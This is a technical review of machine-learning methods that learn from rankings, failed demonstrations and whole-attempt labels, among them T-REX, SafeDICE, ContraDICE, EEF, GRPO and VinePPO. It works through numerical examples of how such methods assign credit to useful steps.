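| Full ranking | 190 | 0.006 |

The best result with labels was about 140 times worse than the result with the full ranking. Labeling all 20 walks was worse than labeling only four, even though it ordered 25 times as many pairs. Two classes seem to fail in the middle of the ranking, because the tenth and eleventh walks may be almost equally good but get opposite labels.

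These results are only suggestive, mainly because the inference method changed along with the labels. Bayesian REX assumes only that a higher-ranked walk probably has a higher total reward. The older method belongs to a family of methods that assume each action in a good demonstration is probably the best one available. That is a poor assumption even for the best of 20 random walks.

Another experiment in the same appendix suggests that the method matters a great deal. The researchers gave Bayesian REX 20 optimal demonstrations and only the information that these were better than random walks, which amounts to labeling the demonstrations good and the random walks bad. The policy loss was 0.034, which is worse than 0.006 but far better than any result with labels in the table. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the demonstrations were much better and the two classes were far apart.

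A clean comparison would give Bayesian REX the same 20 walks but only the 100 pairs that come from labeling ten good and ten bad. It might do quite well, since a full ranking of ten walks, which has only 45 pairs, brought the loss down to 0.026.

The 50% split also differs from a uniform failure label because it puts mediocre walks in the good group as well as near misses in the bad group. Labeling by success normally causes only the second error. The closest match to a uniform failure label would be one good walk and 19 bad ones, which the researchers did not try. Policy loss also measures only the final result, so the test doesn't show whether any useful behavior became less likely.

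### Wrong rankings and misleading features

Finer labels give a grader more chances to be wrong. In one test of T-REX, the researchers swapped neighboring attempts in a ranking for a simulated hopping robot. The method still performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare Atari attempts, with six judgments per pair, and dropped the pairs judged a tie or "Not Sure". Only 63% to 88% of the remaining pairs were in the right order, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

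Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 in effect learns each attempt's average rating. Random errors partly cancel in that average, so R4 can recover the right order even when many single ratings are wrong. When they moved 80% of simulated ratings up or down by one class, R4 did about as well as the older method did with 10% moved. But averaging does not remove errors that all graders share. If every grader looks at the number of tests passed, D will always be wrongly rated above B, however many ratings are collected.

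A correct ranking can also mislead, because the network may learn to predict it from an incidental feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a known example from reinforcement learning, the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. They found that irrelevant features, labeling errors and information hidden from the network all made it worse. Training a policy on such a reward tended to push the policy into unfamiliar situations where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. T-REX had a similar problem in Pong, where its learned reward favored long games without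 a clear winner.

Good and bad labels are probably more prone to this problem than rankings. With one success and 19 failures, any feature found only in the success is enough to predict every label. If the successful repair happened to be the longest, the network could learn to reward length. Ranking the failures would contradict that explanation unless their lengths followed the same order. Another remedy is to ask for reasons along with the comparisons, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does.

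### Which step made the difference

A ranking orders whole attempts, so it doesn't identify which step made one better. In the pair above, the update raises the reward for steps only B took, including the patch with the wrong boundary, and lowers the reward for steps only D took. The reward for reading the bug report doesn't change, because both attempts include that step and the increase and decrease cancel.

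More comparisons can help identify which steps account for a ranking. If demonstrations A and B differ only in the final patch, ranking A above B raises the reward for A's correct patch and lowers it for B's wrong one, while the rewards for the shared steps cancel.

T-REX makes credit assignment harder in one way, because it trains mostly on short excerpts that are given the rank of the whole attempt, and an excerpt from a low-ranked attempt may contain its best steps. In most Atari games, the researchers reduced this problem by starting the better attempt's excerpt no earlier than the worse one's, which avoids comparing the late progress of a poor attempt with the slow start of a good one.

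Useful steps in a low-ranked attempt can therefore still lose reward, as they can under a uniform failure label. But a full ranking assigns more losses to worse attempts. Among 20 ranked attempts, the second-best wins 18 comparisons and loses one, while the worst loses all 19. If the same attempts are labeled as one success and 19 failures, the second-best and the worst each lose one comparison and win none.

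## Imitation methods that steer away from failed demonstrations

Learning from rankings requires someone to rank the failures. Other imitation methods need only a set of attempts marked as failures, sometimes along with successes or unmarked attempts, and they train the policy to behave differently from the failures. These methods differ in which parts of a failed attempt they train the policy to avoid.

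### Searching close to a failure

People who cannot yet do a task often err in both directions, for example by pushing an object too gently and then too hard. In *Donut as I do* (2011), Grollman and Billard taught robots using only failed human attempts. Their longer account, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), explains that an exact repeat of a failed attempt will probably fail again, but a successful movement is likely to be similar because the person was trying to succeed. The variation among the person's attempts suggests how far from them the robot should search. In one task, the robot had to make a foam block stand on end after two failed attempts by a person.

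At each position of its joint, the robot has to choose a speed. Ordinary imitation would fit a bell curve to the speeds in the demonstrations and use the average. Grollman and Billard instead combine two bell curves, both centered on that average:

density of a speed = 2 × wide curve − narrow curve

The resulting distribution has a dip in the middle and a peak on either side, which is why it is called a "donut". Suppose the failed attempts pass through one position at an average of 1.0 radians per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the search can reach three standard deviations from the mean, as in the researchers' illustration, full exploration makes 0.7 and 1.3 the most likely speeds and gives 1.0 a density of zero. Where the attempts hardly vary, the dip disappears and the robot copies them.

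The method therefore treats whatever the failures have in common as correct. In the software example, B and C both opened the faulty function, so a learner using this method would keep that step and vary the ones after it. This assumption suits near misses but would suit D poorly.

The dip can also be in the wrong place. If one attempt was too slow and another too fast by the same amount, the right speed may be their average, but the donut avoids that average when one curve covers both attempts. The robot adds each new failure to its model and tries again, so it may still find the right speed. Grollman and Billard conclude that failures help a robot discover successful movements, but that tasks with more dimensions will probably need extra information from the user. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard later applied a version of the method to robot table tennis in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations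 in Unreliable Systems*. Learning from failed human attempts was faster than using a random strategy, especially in higher dimensions.

### Matching the successes and leaving the failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) use both successful and failed demonstrations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. They point out that a failed attempt is ambiguous because it could be wrong throughout or wrong in only one feature. Their method matches the average feature counts of the successes, moves away from those of the failures and otherwise keeps the policy as random as possible.

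For feature *k*, let s_k be the average count in the successes, f_k the average count in the failures and m_k the policy's own. H measures the policy's randomness. The method solves

maximize H + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k²

subject to m_k = s_k and m_k − f_k = z_k for every feature.

Here z_k is the gap between the policy and the failures, θ_k is the weight on that gap, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The best weight turns out to be

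θ_k = (m_k − f_k) / λ

and the method adds it to the reward for each occurrence of the feature. If successes and failures start from the same situations, a policy that matches the successes has m_k = s_k, so the failures contribute (s_k − f_k)/λ. That is negative for any feature that is more common in failures than in successes.

The table applies this to two invented cases, a robot that has to pick up an object and an online shopping agent that can open the next page of search results.

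| Step | In successes | In failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the object | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Grasp the object | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Drop the object | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Open the next page | 10% | 60% | −50 points |

The contrast works as intended for the robot. It reached and grasped in every attempt, failed or successful, so only the drop loses reward. If the same failures had been penalized uniformly, with no successes for comparison, reaching and grasping would have lost reward along with the drop.

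With the shopper, the contrast penalizes a useful action. Suppose opening the next page is only needed on hard tasks, where the first page has nothing suitable:

| Tasks | Opened the next page | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | Yes | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Hard | No | 30 | 0 | 30 |

On hard tasks, opening the next page raises the success rate from 0 to 14%. It is still six times as common in failures as in successes, because hard tasks mostly fail whatever the agent does. Comparing attempts only within the hard tasks would show that it helps, since all ten successes there opened the next page and only two thirds of the failures did. GRPO is partly protected from mistaking a helpful action for a harmful one in this way, because it compares attempts at the same problem.

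So a method that contrasts failures with successes suppresses a useful behavior only if that behavior is more common in the failures than in the successes. Even a behavior that appears in every failure is not suppressed if it also appears in every success. The useful behaviors most likely to be more common in failures are those that agents turn to when a task is going badly, such as searching further, backing out of a mistake or rechecking.

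Even when the condition is met, Shiarlis and colleagues' method may not suppress opening the next page, because the constraint m_k = s_k still requires the policy to do so as often as the successes do, at least from the starting points they cover. Failures have more influence where the successes provide no information about the reward. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward learned from successes alone was flat around an obstacle, and adding failures correctly made it low there. However, successes are scarcest on hard tasks, so they would do the least to counteract a misplaced penalty there.

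In one of the paper's tests, the failures were partly right. A simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, and the failures came from an agent rewarded for both reaching the target and hitting the obstacle. Learning from these failures and the successes still gave a better policy than learning from the successes alone. The policy kept going to the target even though the failures did too. But the failures probably reached the target no more often than the successes did, so this test resembles the example of the dropped object, not that of the next page. For another test, the researchers recorded 59 failures by driving a simulated robot badly on purpose, for example into people, and deliberate failures like these contain little worth keeping.

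### Subtracting bad data from a mixture

Hand-chosen features are impractical for many tasks. Several newer methods instead compare how often each action occurs in each situation, and they learn entirely from recorded attempts.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, start from a small set of attempts marked bad and a large unmarked set that mixes good and bad. If a share α of the unmarked data is bad, simple algebra recovers the good part:

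good = (mixture − α × bad) / (1 − α)

In the shopping example, half of the 200 attempts failed, and the agent opened the next page in 35% of all attempts and 60% of failures. If we treat these percentages as action frequencies, removing the failures' contribution gives (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.10, the rate in the successes. The action becomes rarer than it was across all attempts because it is more common in failures, but it does not fall below its rate in successes.

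That result depends on knowing α. SafeDICE sets it to the smallest ratio of mixture frequency to bad frequency in the data, which is the largest value that doesn't make any estimated good frequency negative. This estimate is accurate if bad attempts contain some action that good ones almost never take, and too high otherwise. If opening the next page had the smallest ratio in the shopping data, α would be set to 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58, and SafeDICE would estimate that good attempts never open the next page.

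Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, introduced ContraDICE, which uses separate good and bad sets as well as unmarked data. It minimizes

D(policy, good) − α × D(policy, bad)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here α is the weight on avoiding bad behavior, and keeping it below 1 makes the problem much easier to solve. For a single isolated choice, the solution is proportional to (good / bad^α)^(1/(1−α)). If good demonstrations open the next page 10% of the time and bad ones 60%, then with α at 0.5 the policy opens it only 0.8% of the time. This objective can therefore push a useful action well below its rate in the good demonstrations, which an exact match to the successes would rule out. The full algorithm uses an approximation and takes account of what each action leads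 to, so its results would differ somewhat.

An earlier method, *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024), has no set of good demonstrations to match. It learns a reward that is low on the bad attempts and high elsewhere, and trains the policy to differ as much as possible from the bad attempts. It uses the unlabeled data mainly to make its estimates more accurate.

### What these experiments counted as bad

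In the *SafeDICE* and *UNIQ* experiments, bad attempts were those that broke a safety limit, though many of them did the task very well. These are near misses of a kind, but they differ from B and C, which failed at the task itself.

They do allow a rough check of the condition. In *UNIQ*, two simulated robots, a point and a car, either moved to a series of goals or pressed a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. The table compares UNIQ, on the first version of each task, with a policy that copied all the unmarked data.

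| Task | Score, copying everything | Score, UNIQ | Safety cost, copying everything | Safety cost, UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 26.8 | 20.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Car, goals | 32.0 | 21.0 | 43.4 | 15.4 |
| Point, buttons | 25.9 | 8.8 | 92.9 | 12.2 |
| Car, buttons | 14.1 | 2.3 | 132.3 | 35.9 |

UNIQ was much safer on every task, but it kept 77% of the score on the first task and only 16% on the last. Safe and unsafe attempts scored about the same only on the first task. On the others, the unsafe attempts scored much higher, so productive behavior was presumably more common in the bad data. Hoang and colleagues similarly say that scores were low on the button tasks because avoiding the undesired actions left no high-scoring options. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the safe attempts on those tasks scored less to begin with. They also acknowledge that an undesirable attempt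 may contain good actions, and leave extracting them to future work.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It imitates high-scoring attempts that may be unsafe, but allows only actions that also occur in a set of safe demonstrations. The safe set determines which actions are allowed but not how often to take them, so a useful action that is rare in the safe set can become common in the policy.

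The ContraDICE experiments used ordinary poor performance as the bad examples. The good set was a single expert attempt, and for simulated walking the bad set was ten attempts by a random or partly trained policy. Across 18 data sets, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly expert, against 78.8 for a version that ignored the bad set. Marking whole attempts as bad therefore helped a lot. But the method had little chance to do harm, because random behavior contains few useful steps that experts take less often.

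A kitchen task was probably the closest to B or C. Its bad attempts appear to come from data sets of partly completed or mixed chores. Using these attempts raised the score from 45.8 to 53.1 on one data set and from 20.3 to 48.9 on the other, although results varied widely between runs. None of these experiments measured whether a particular useful action became rarer.

### Useful actions in failed shopping attempts

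In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) counted particular actions. They studied WebShop, a simulated store with over a million real Amazon products, where an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request. The expert, GPT-4, succeeded in 4,106 of 11,338 attempts. The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The standard approach, *rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), trains the learner on the expert's successes, then on its own successes, and repeats. After this training, the learner still failed about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. In many of them, it bought an item from the first page of results even when none fitted. It seldom used *Next*, which shows more results, or *Back*, which returns to the search. On some of these tasks, GPT-4 had used *Next* sensibly before failing for another reason. When one customer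 wanted a memory-foam loveseat, the RFT agent bought an ordinary loveseat from the first page, while the agent trained with the researchers' new method found the right one on the second page.

That method, Exploring Expert Failures or EEF, tests which parts of a failed attempt help. It lets the learner take over at five evenly spaced points and checks whether it succeeds. Suppose a failed expert attempt has 12 actions, so the learner takes over after actions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It fails from the start but succeeds after actions 2 and 8:

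- Actions 1–2 turned a losing position into a winning one, so the learner trains on them and on its own successful finish.
- Actions 3–4 turned a winning position into a losing one, so the method leaves them out.
- Actions 5–8 recovered from that mistake, so the learner trains on them as a way out of the position after action 4.
- Actions 9–10 lost the position again, and the method leaves them out too.

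The method never penalizes an action. It coarsely filters failed attempts by step, an approach researchers also apply to coding agents. It requires an environment that can restart from any point, which a simulated store allows and a real one generally would not. It also tests each point only once per round. If the learner had a 10% chance of success from every point, at least one of five points would look helpful 41% of the time, even if the expert's actions had contributed nothing.

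Lan and colleagues compared EEF with several other ways of using failures. NAT, by Wang and colleagues, marks each training attempt as correct or incorrect, so every action in a failure gets the same mark. ETO pairs the learner's own attempts with expert demonstrations and trains the learner to make the better attempt in each pair more likely relative to the worse, so it also penalizes a failure as a whole. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. The smaller WebShop set has 2,835 expert attempts, and ScienceWorld is a text game of science experiments.

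| Training | Treatment of failures | WebShop | WebShop, smaller set | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's successes | Discarded | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| All expert attempts | Copied | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| NAT | Copied, marked as wrong | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| ETO | Penalized as a whole | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| RFT, one try per task | Discarded | 52.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RFT, six tries per task | Discarded | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
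| EEF, GPT-4's attempts | Helpful parts copied | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF, GPT-3.5's attempts added | Helpful parts copied | 62.0% | 50.0% | – |

EEF's best WebShop result is 62.0%, against 53.6% for training on successes alone. EEF scored 58.4% in a fairer comparison, where both agents learned from the same expert data and had the same number of tries per task in each round. The main WebShop percentages are all multiples of 0.4, so there were probably 250 test tasks. The 4.8-point gap would then be 12 tasks, which could be partly luck, but EEF also led by 5 to 6 points on the other two data sets.

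The researchers also checked whether extra sampling could explain the gain, a control that the AIME experiment with good prefixes lacked. In one round of training on the smaller WebShop set, EEF reached 40% with two tries per task, while restarting from the beginning stayed below 40% even with 11 tries.

Adding GPT-3.5's attempts helped even though GPT-3.5 completed only 23.2% of the tasks, about half as many as the learner did after copying GPT-4's successes. So a learner can get useful steps from an agent that is worse overall. GPT-3.5 used *Back* more than any other agent tested, and that may be what the learner gained from it.

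Adding marked failures, as NAT does, helped in its developers' own tests on math problems, but on the full WebShop set it cut the success rate from 46.4% to 37.2%. Copying the failures unmarked gave the same rate. Nearly two thirds of the expert attempts in that set were failures, and the learner evidently picked up their mistakes despite the marks.

### Did whole-attempt labels suppress *Next* and *Back*?

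ETO also did worse than copying the expert's successes, which fits the claim that penalizing whole attempts does harm. The counts of *Next* and *Back* are a more direct test. For each action, this table gives the share of test tasks in which each agent used it, and the share in which the agent used it and succeeded.

| Agent | Used *Next* | Used it and succeeded | Used *Back* | Used it and succeeded |
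|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| Expert's successes | 13.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| ETO | 9.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| RFT, one try per task | 9.6% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% |
| EEF, GPT-4's attempts | 13.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| EEF, GPT-3.5's attempts added | 13.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | 9.6% |

GPT-4 succeeded in 35.6% of tasks, so *Next* appears in about 8% of its successes (2.8/35.6) and 22% of its failures (14.0/64.4). *Back* appears in about 8% of its successes and 17% of its failures. Because both actions are more common in failures, a method that contrasted GPT-4's successes with its failures would tend to penalize them, much as in the invented shopping example.

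ETO, however, penalizes the learner's own failures. When an agent is trained on the expert's successes, *Next* appears in 9% of the agent's successes and 16% of its failures, while *Back* appears in about 4% of each. If that agent resembles ETO's starting point, the penalty should have made *Next* rarer and had little effect on how often *Back* appears.

Use of *Next* fell from 13.2% to 9.6% of tasks under both ETO and RFT, even though RFT penalizes nothing. RFT keeps attempts that already succeed, which favors easy tasks where the first page is enough. Use of *Back* rose to 8.4% under RFT but stayed at 3.2% under ETO, so ETO may have suppressed it relative to RFT, although the condition gave no reason to expect that. The counts are small (about 8 tasks under ETO and 21 under RFT), and ETO differs from RFT in more than the penalty.

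The agent that copied the expert's successes and the agent trained with EEF both used *Next* in 13.2% of tasks, but EEF raised the success rate on those tasks from 33% to 52%, and adding GPT-3.5's attempts raised it to 70%. For *Next*, the failures mostly improved the learner's skill at finishing the task after opening another page. Counting how often an agent takes a useful action would not measure this improvement.

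## When successes cancel a penalty on a useful step, and when they do not

A useful step that appears mostly in failed attempts can still become more likely with training, because the successes that contain it raise its probability again. The third premise of the suppression argument is that successes do not cancel the penalty this way.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes writes a test that reproduces the bug before it edits anything, and call this step X. Half of the agent's attempts include X, and 30% of those succeed. Only 10% of the others do, so the overall success rate is 20%. If training subtracts that average from each reward, a success gets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 and a failure gets −0.2. Over 100 attempts, the scores add up like this:

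| | Successes | Failures | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts with X | 15 × 0.8 = +12 | 35 × −0.2 = −7 | +5 | +0.10 |
| 50 attempts without X | 5 × 0.8 = +4 | 45 × −0.2 = −9 | −5 | −0.10 |

X appears in 15 of the 20 successes and 35 of the 80 failures, so training penalizes 70% of the attempts with X. But training still favors X overall, because X appears in a larger share of the successes (75%) than of the failures (44%). As in the shopping example, the overall effect depends on which share is larger.

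### Why the label works on average

The *state* s is everything that has happened so far in an attempt, such as the bug report and the files the agent has read. With rewards of 0 and 1, three quantities describe an action a in that state:

- V(s), the value of the state, is the policy's chance of success from there.
- Q(s, a), the value of the action, is its chance of success after taking a there.
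- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action.

The *policy gradient* is the average change that training makes to the policy:

average update = E[ Σ (R − b) ∇log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π(a | s) is the change to the network's weights that makes the action more likely. R is the attempt's reward, and b is the average that training subtracts from it. The sum covers every step of an attempt, and E is the average over attempts by the current policy.

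R is the same for every step of one attempt. But across all the attempts in which the policy takes action a in state s, the average of R is Q(s, a), by definition. The choice of b makes no difference on average, as long as it doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one:

Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Replacing R with Q(s, a) and b with V(s) therefore leaves the average unchanged:

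average update = E[ Σ A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ]

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) starts from this second form. With enough attempts, labeling whole attempts changes the policy in the same way as scoring each step by its advantage. For X, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, as in the table. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which mainly changes the size of the update.

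Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a similar result for a single GRPO group. When several attempts begin with the same text, their combined update to that opening is the same as if GRPO had scored the opening by their average reward. The proof assumes a common variant of GRPO that makes one update per batch. In a training run on math problems with six attempts per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained shared openings. Some of those openings may have been only a few words long, but shared openings covered more of each attempt as training went on.

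A step like X rarely appears twice with the same wording in the same state, so canceling its penalty through successes also depends on the network generalizing across similar states. That generalization can spread penalties as well as rewards.

### Too few attempts to cancel

Results in a small group can differ widely from the average over many attempts. If four attempts contain X and each has a 70% chance of failing, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. When that happens, X gets a net penalty if any other attempt in the group succeeds, and no update if the whole group fails.

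In a group of eight, with four attempts of each kind, the success rates above give these results:

| Successes in the group | Update to X | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| More with X than without | Correctly positive | 60% |
| Equal numbers | None | 29% |
| Fewer with X than without | Wrongly negative | 11% |

With 32 attempts of each kind, the update would have the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. Small groups therefore make training noisy, but they don't consistently push X down. The errors may not cancel out, though, because once the policy is less likely to take X, training has fewer chances to correct the error.

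### Resampling from the middle of an attempt

VinePPO reduces this noise by estimating values from sampled continuations. Jeon and colleagues did this too, but VinePPO does it at every step of an attempt, with nine continuations by default. It estimates a step's advantage as the change in value across that step. If three of nine continuations succeed from just before X and five of nine from just after it, X gets an estimated advantage of (5 − 3)/9 = +0.22, even if the original attempt failed.

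Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict values. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values. VinePPO reached higher accuracy on math problems than PPO or GRPO, and its accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. With VinePPO, a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, although each round of training took up to five times as long. When PPO's second network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

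The researchers also found that most steps had an advantage close to zero. The penalty on a typical step in a failed attempt is therefore mostly noise.

Resampling can also introduce error. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, notes that the estimates are unbiased only for the exact sampling procedure used. Restarting a model from saved text, for example, can differ from resuming the original run. Resampling also takes more compute as the number of continuations and the number of points increase.

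Detecting a small difference in value takes many continuations. If one opening succeeds 55% of the time and another 60%, the estimated difference after 200 continuations from each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the true difference. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in groups of eight attempts at math problems. They compared each attempt's opening with the other attempts' openings at the same position. With eight continuations per opening, the estimated advantages of early steps often had the wrong sign, sometimes more than half the time. The signs were reliable when all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, but those groups offered little to learn from.

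Teng and colleagues report that these estimates were less accurate than giving every step GRPO's whole-attempt advantage, and that resampling became consistently better only at about 512 continuations. This is surprising because an attempt's final result is itself a single continuation, and an average of eight should usually be more accurate than one. The comparison is based on example groups, so it may not hold in general. It also doesn't contradict the VinePPO results, because VinePPO compares each state with the one just before it in the same attempt, and its results measure what the policy learned from many noisy estimates together.

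Their own method resamples at only one point, between a sixth of the way and halfway through. It averaged 48.7% on six math benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 34.3% for GRPO. When they scored each opening by a single result instead of the average of eight continuations, the method still reached 46.6%. Better estimates of the opening's value account for about 2 points of the 14-point gain over GRPO, and the rest came from other changes.

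### Comparing attempts that share a step

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, so a learner can compare them without sampling any continuations. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merges steps that take the same action in the same state with the same result, then gives each merged step the average of its attempts' advantages. Steps that appear in only one attempt keep that attempt's advantage. If a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 and a successful one with +1 both open the faulty function, that step gets an advantage of 0.

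This averaging should not change the total update for steps with identical contexts, because Sullivan and Koller's proof implies that the separate updates already add up to the same amount. SALT can still make a difference because it treats two states as the same if their last three actions and observations match, even if earlier ones differ. It can therefore credit a correct step in a failed attempt that went wrong much earlier.

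On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, SALT raised GRPO's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each figure averages three training runs, which varied by a few points. With groups of only four attempts, plain GRPO did slightly better than SALT, probably because the attempts had too little in common. Matching steps by only the latest action and observation also hurt SALT's performance, because it merged steps from different situations.

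Other methods compare different actions taken in the same state. GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, scores each action by how its attempt ended. *Back to the Definition* (2026) links attempts into a graph and scores an action by the change in value between the states before and after it. Suppose three attempts reach the same state after different first steps, and only the one that began with X fails. GiGPO gives X a result of 0. The graph method values the shared state at about 2/3, so it doesn't penalize X for the later failure.

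*AdaStep* (2026) keeps GiGPO's comparison but gives it less weight where it is unreliable. The weight depends on how much of the variance in rewards comes from the choice of action. In the first example with X, rewards have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and whether the agent takes X accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of that. The other 94% or so comes from other sources.

A simpler approach is to leave shared steps out of the update. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnoses its own attempt, picks the turn where it went wrong and tries again from there. Training then excludes everything before that turn in both attempts, so a late mistake can't lower the probability of a good opening. When those earlier turns were included, scores were lower on eight of nine benchmarks and unchanged on the other, but the largest drop was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ALFWorld the score fell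 from 0.928 to 0.914.

The limited gain from removing penalties on good openings may understate the harm they do. R3L also triples the weight of successes, which already offsets some of those penalties, and the mask that removes the penalties also removes the credit that an opening like X gets from successes.

### Attempts by another policy

All these averages assume that the current policy made the attempts. Suppose an older policy succeeded in 5% of its attempts with X and 20% of those without it, while the current policy succeeds in 40% of attempts with X and 20% of those without. If each policy takes X half the time, the old attempts give X an advantage of −0.075, although its current advantage is +0.10. Collecting more old attempts would reduce the noise in the estimate but would not correct its sign.

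GRPO partly corrects for outdated attempts by reweighting each token according to how much its probability has changed. But the reweighting doesn't show how the current policy would have finished the attempt. In the WebShop experiments, Lan and colleagues tested this directly by letting the learner take over partway through GPT-4's failed attempts.

A short delay in updating the policy that generates attempts may do little harm. Shi and colleagues tested GRPO with attempts from a copy of the policy that they updated every 1, 5, 10 or 20 training steps. On grade-school math, the score was 0.474 with updates every step and 0.712 with updates every 20 steps. On ALFWorld, the scores at those two intervals were about the same (0.720 and 0.742), but training collapsed when the copy was updated every 10 steps. Even a copy 20 steps old is much closer to the learner than the different model or person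 that produced a typical set of recorded attempts.

### A step that needs a later skill

A useful step can have a negative advantage under the current policy, even when that advantage is estimated perfectly. Suppose step X is writing a test that reproduces the bug, and the agent can write the test but seldom knows how to use its output. The test also takes time, so attempts with X succeed 5% of the time, against 20% without it. If half of the attempts include X, the average success rate is 12.5% and X has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075. If the agent learned to use the output, attempts with X would succeed 80% of the time, the average would rise to 50%, and X's advantage would be 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30.

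The penalty is correct for the present policy, because taking X less often would raise its success rate right away. It is a mistake only relative to a better policy that the agent could learn. More attempts or continuations would confirm the −0.075.

The agent also learns the missing skill from the same label. Suppose attempts with X succeed 80% of the time if the agent uses the output correctly and never otherwise. The agent must then use it correctly in about 6% of those attempts (0.05/0.80), and doing so has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.05 = +0.75. Once it does so more than 25% of the time, attempts with X succeed more often than those without, and training starts to favor X. But the agent may stop writing tests before it gets that far.

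Sullivan and Koller built a small task in which successes do not cancel GRPO's penalty on a useful first choice. A small language model made four left-or-right choices, so there were 16 possible paths. The best path earned 1. In one version, the seven other paths with the same first choice each earned −1, and the eight paths with the opposite first choice each earned 0.7. A model that chooses at random therefore averages −0.75 after the right first choice and 0.7 after the wrong one.

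Models trained with GRPO found the best path early on, but in five runs they never took it in the last 50 of 250 training steps. Sullivan and Koller then divided the update for each shared opening by the number of attempts that shared it. This weakens the penalty on the first choice relative to the updates for later choices, which probably gives the model time to learn the rest of the path. With this change, models took the best path 75% of the time at the end of training. Sullivan and Koller chose the rewards to produce the problem, so the experiment shows that GRPO can discard a good first step, but not how often this happens in practice.

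### Measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that scoring each step by its advantage under the policy being trained gives the same average update as the whole-attempt label. Methods like VinePPO can therefore reduce noise in the update, but they can't remove the penalty on the useful step X when the current policy lacks a skill that a later step needs.

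Their solution is to measure progress with a separate policy, called a *prover*. A step makes progress if it raises the prover's chance of success. Training then scores the step as

Q under the trained policy + α × advantage under the prover

where α sets the weight on progress. The table shows how different provers would judge X, again supposing that half of the attempts include it.

| Policy | Success with X | Success without X | Advantage of X |
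|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 5% | 20% | −0.075 |
| Best of four attempts by the present policy | 19% | 59% | −0.20 |
| Prover with part of the later skill | 40% | 20% | +0.10 |
| Prover that nearly always succeeds | 99% | 99% | 0 |

With α at 1, the partly skilled prover would change X's overall advantage from −0.075 to +0.025. The very strong prover doesn't help, nor would a very weak one, because the first step doesn't affect whether the strong prover succeeds or the weak one fails.

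Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with a prover that takes the best of K attempts by the policy itself. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which magnifies small differences in Q on hard problems. But this probability always rises with Q, so the prover ranks the actions in a state just as the policy does and would also penalize X. Rewarding X requires a prover with at least some of the skill the policy lacks.

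The researchers prove that the guaranteed improvement from each update grows when the prover distinguishes more sharply between actions, and shrinks when its ratings of them conflict with the policy's. A prover that favors X conflicts with the present policy, so following it would lower the success rate at first but might lead to a larger gain later.

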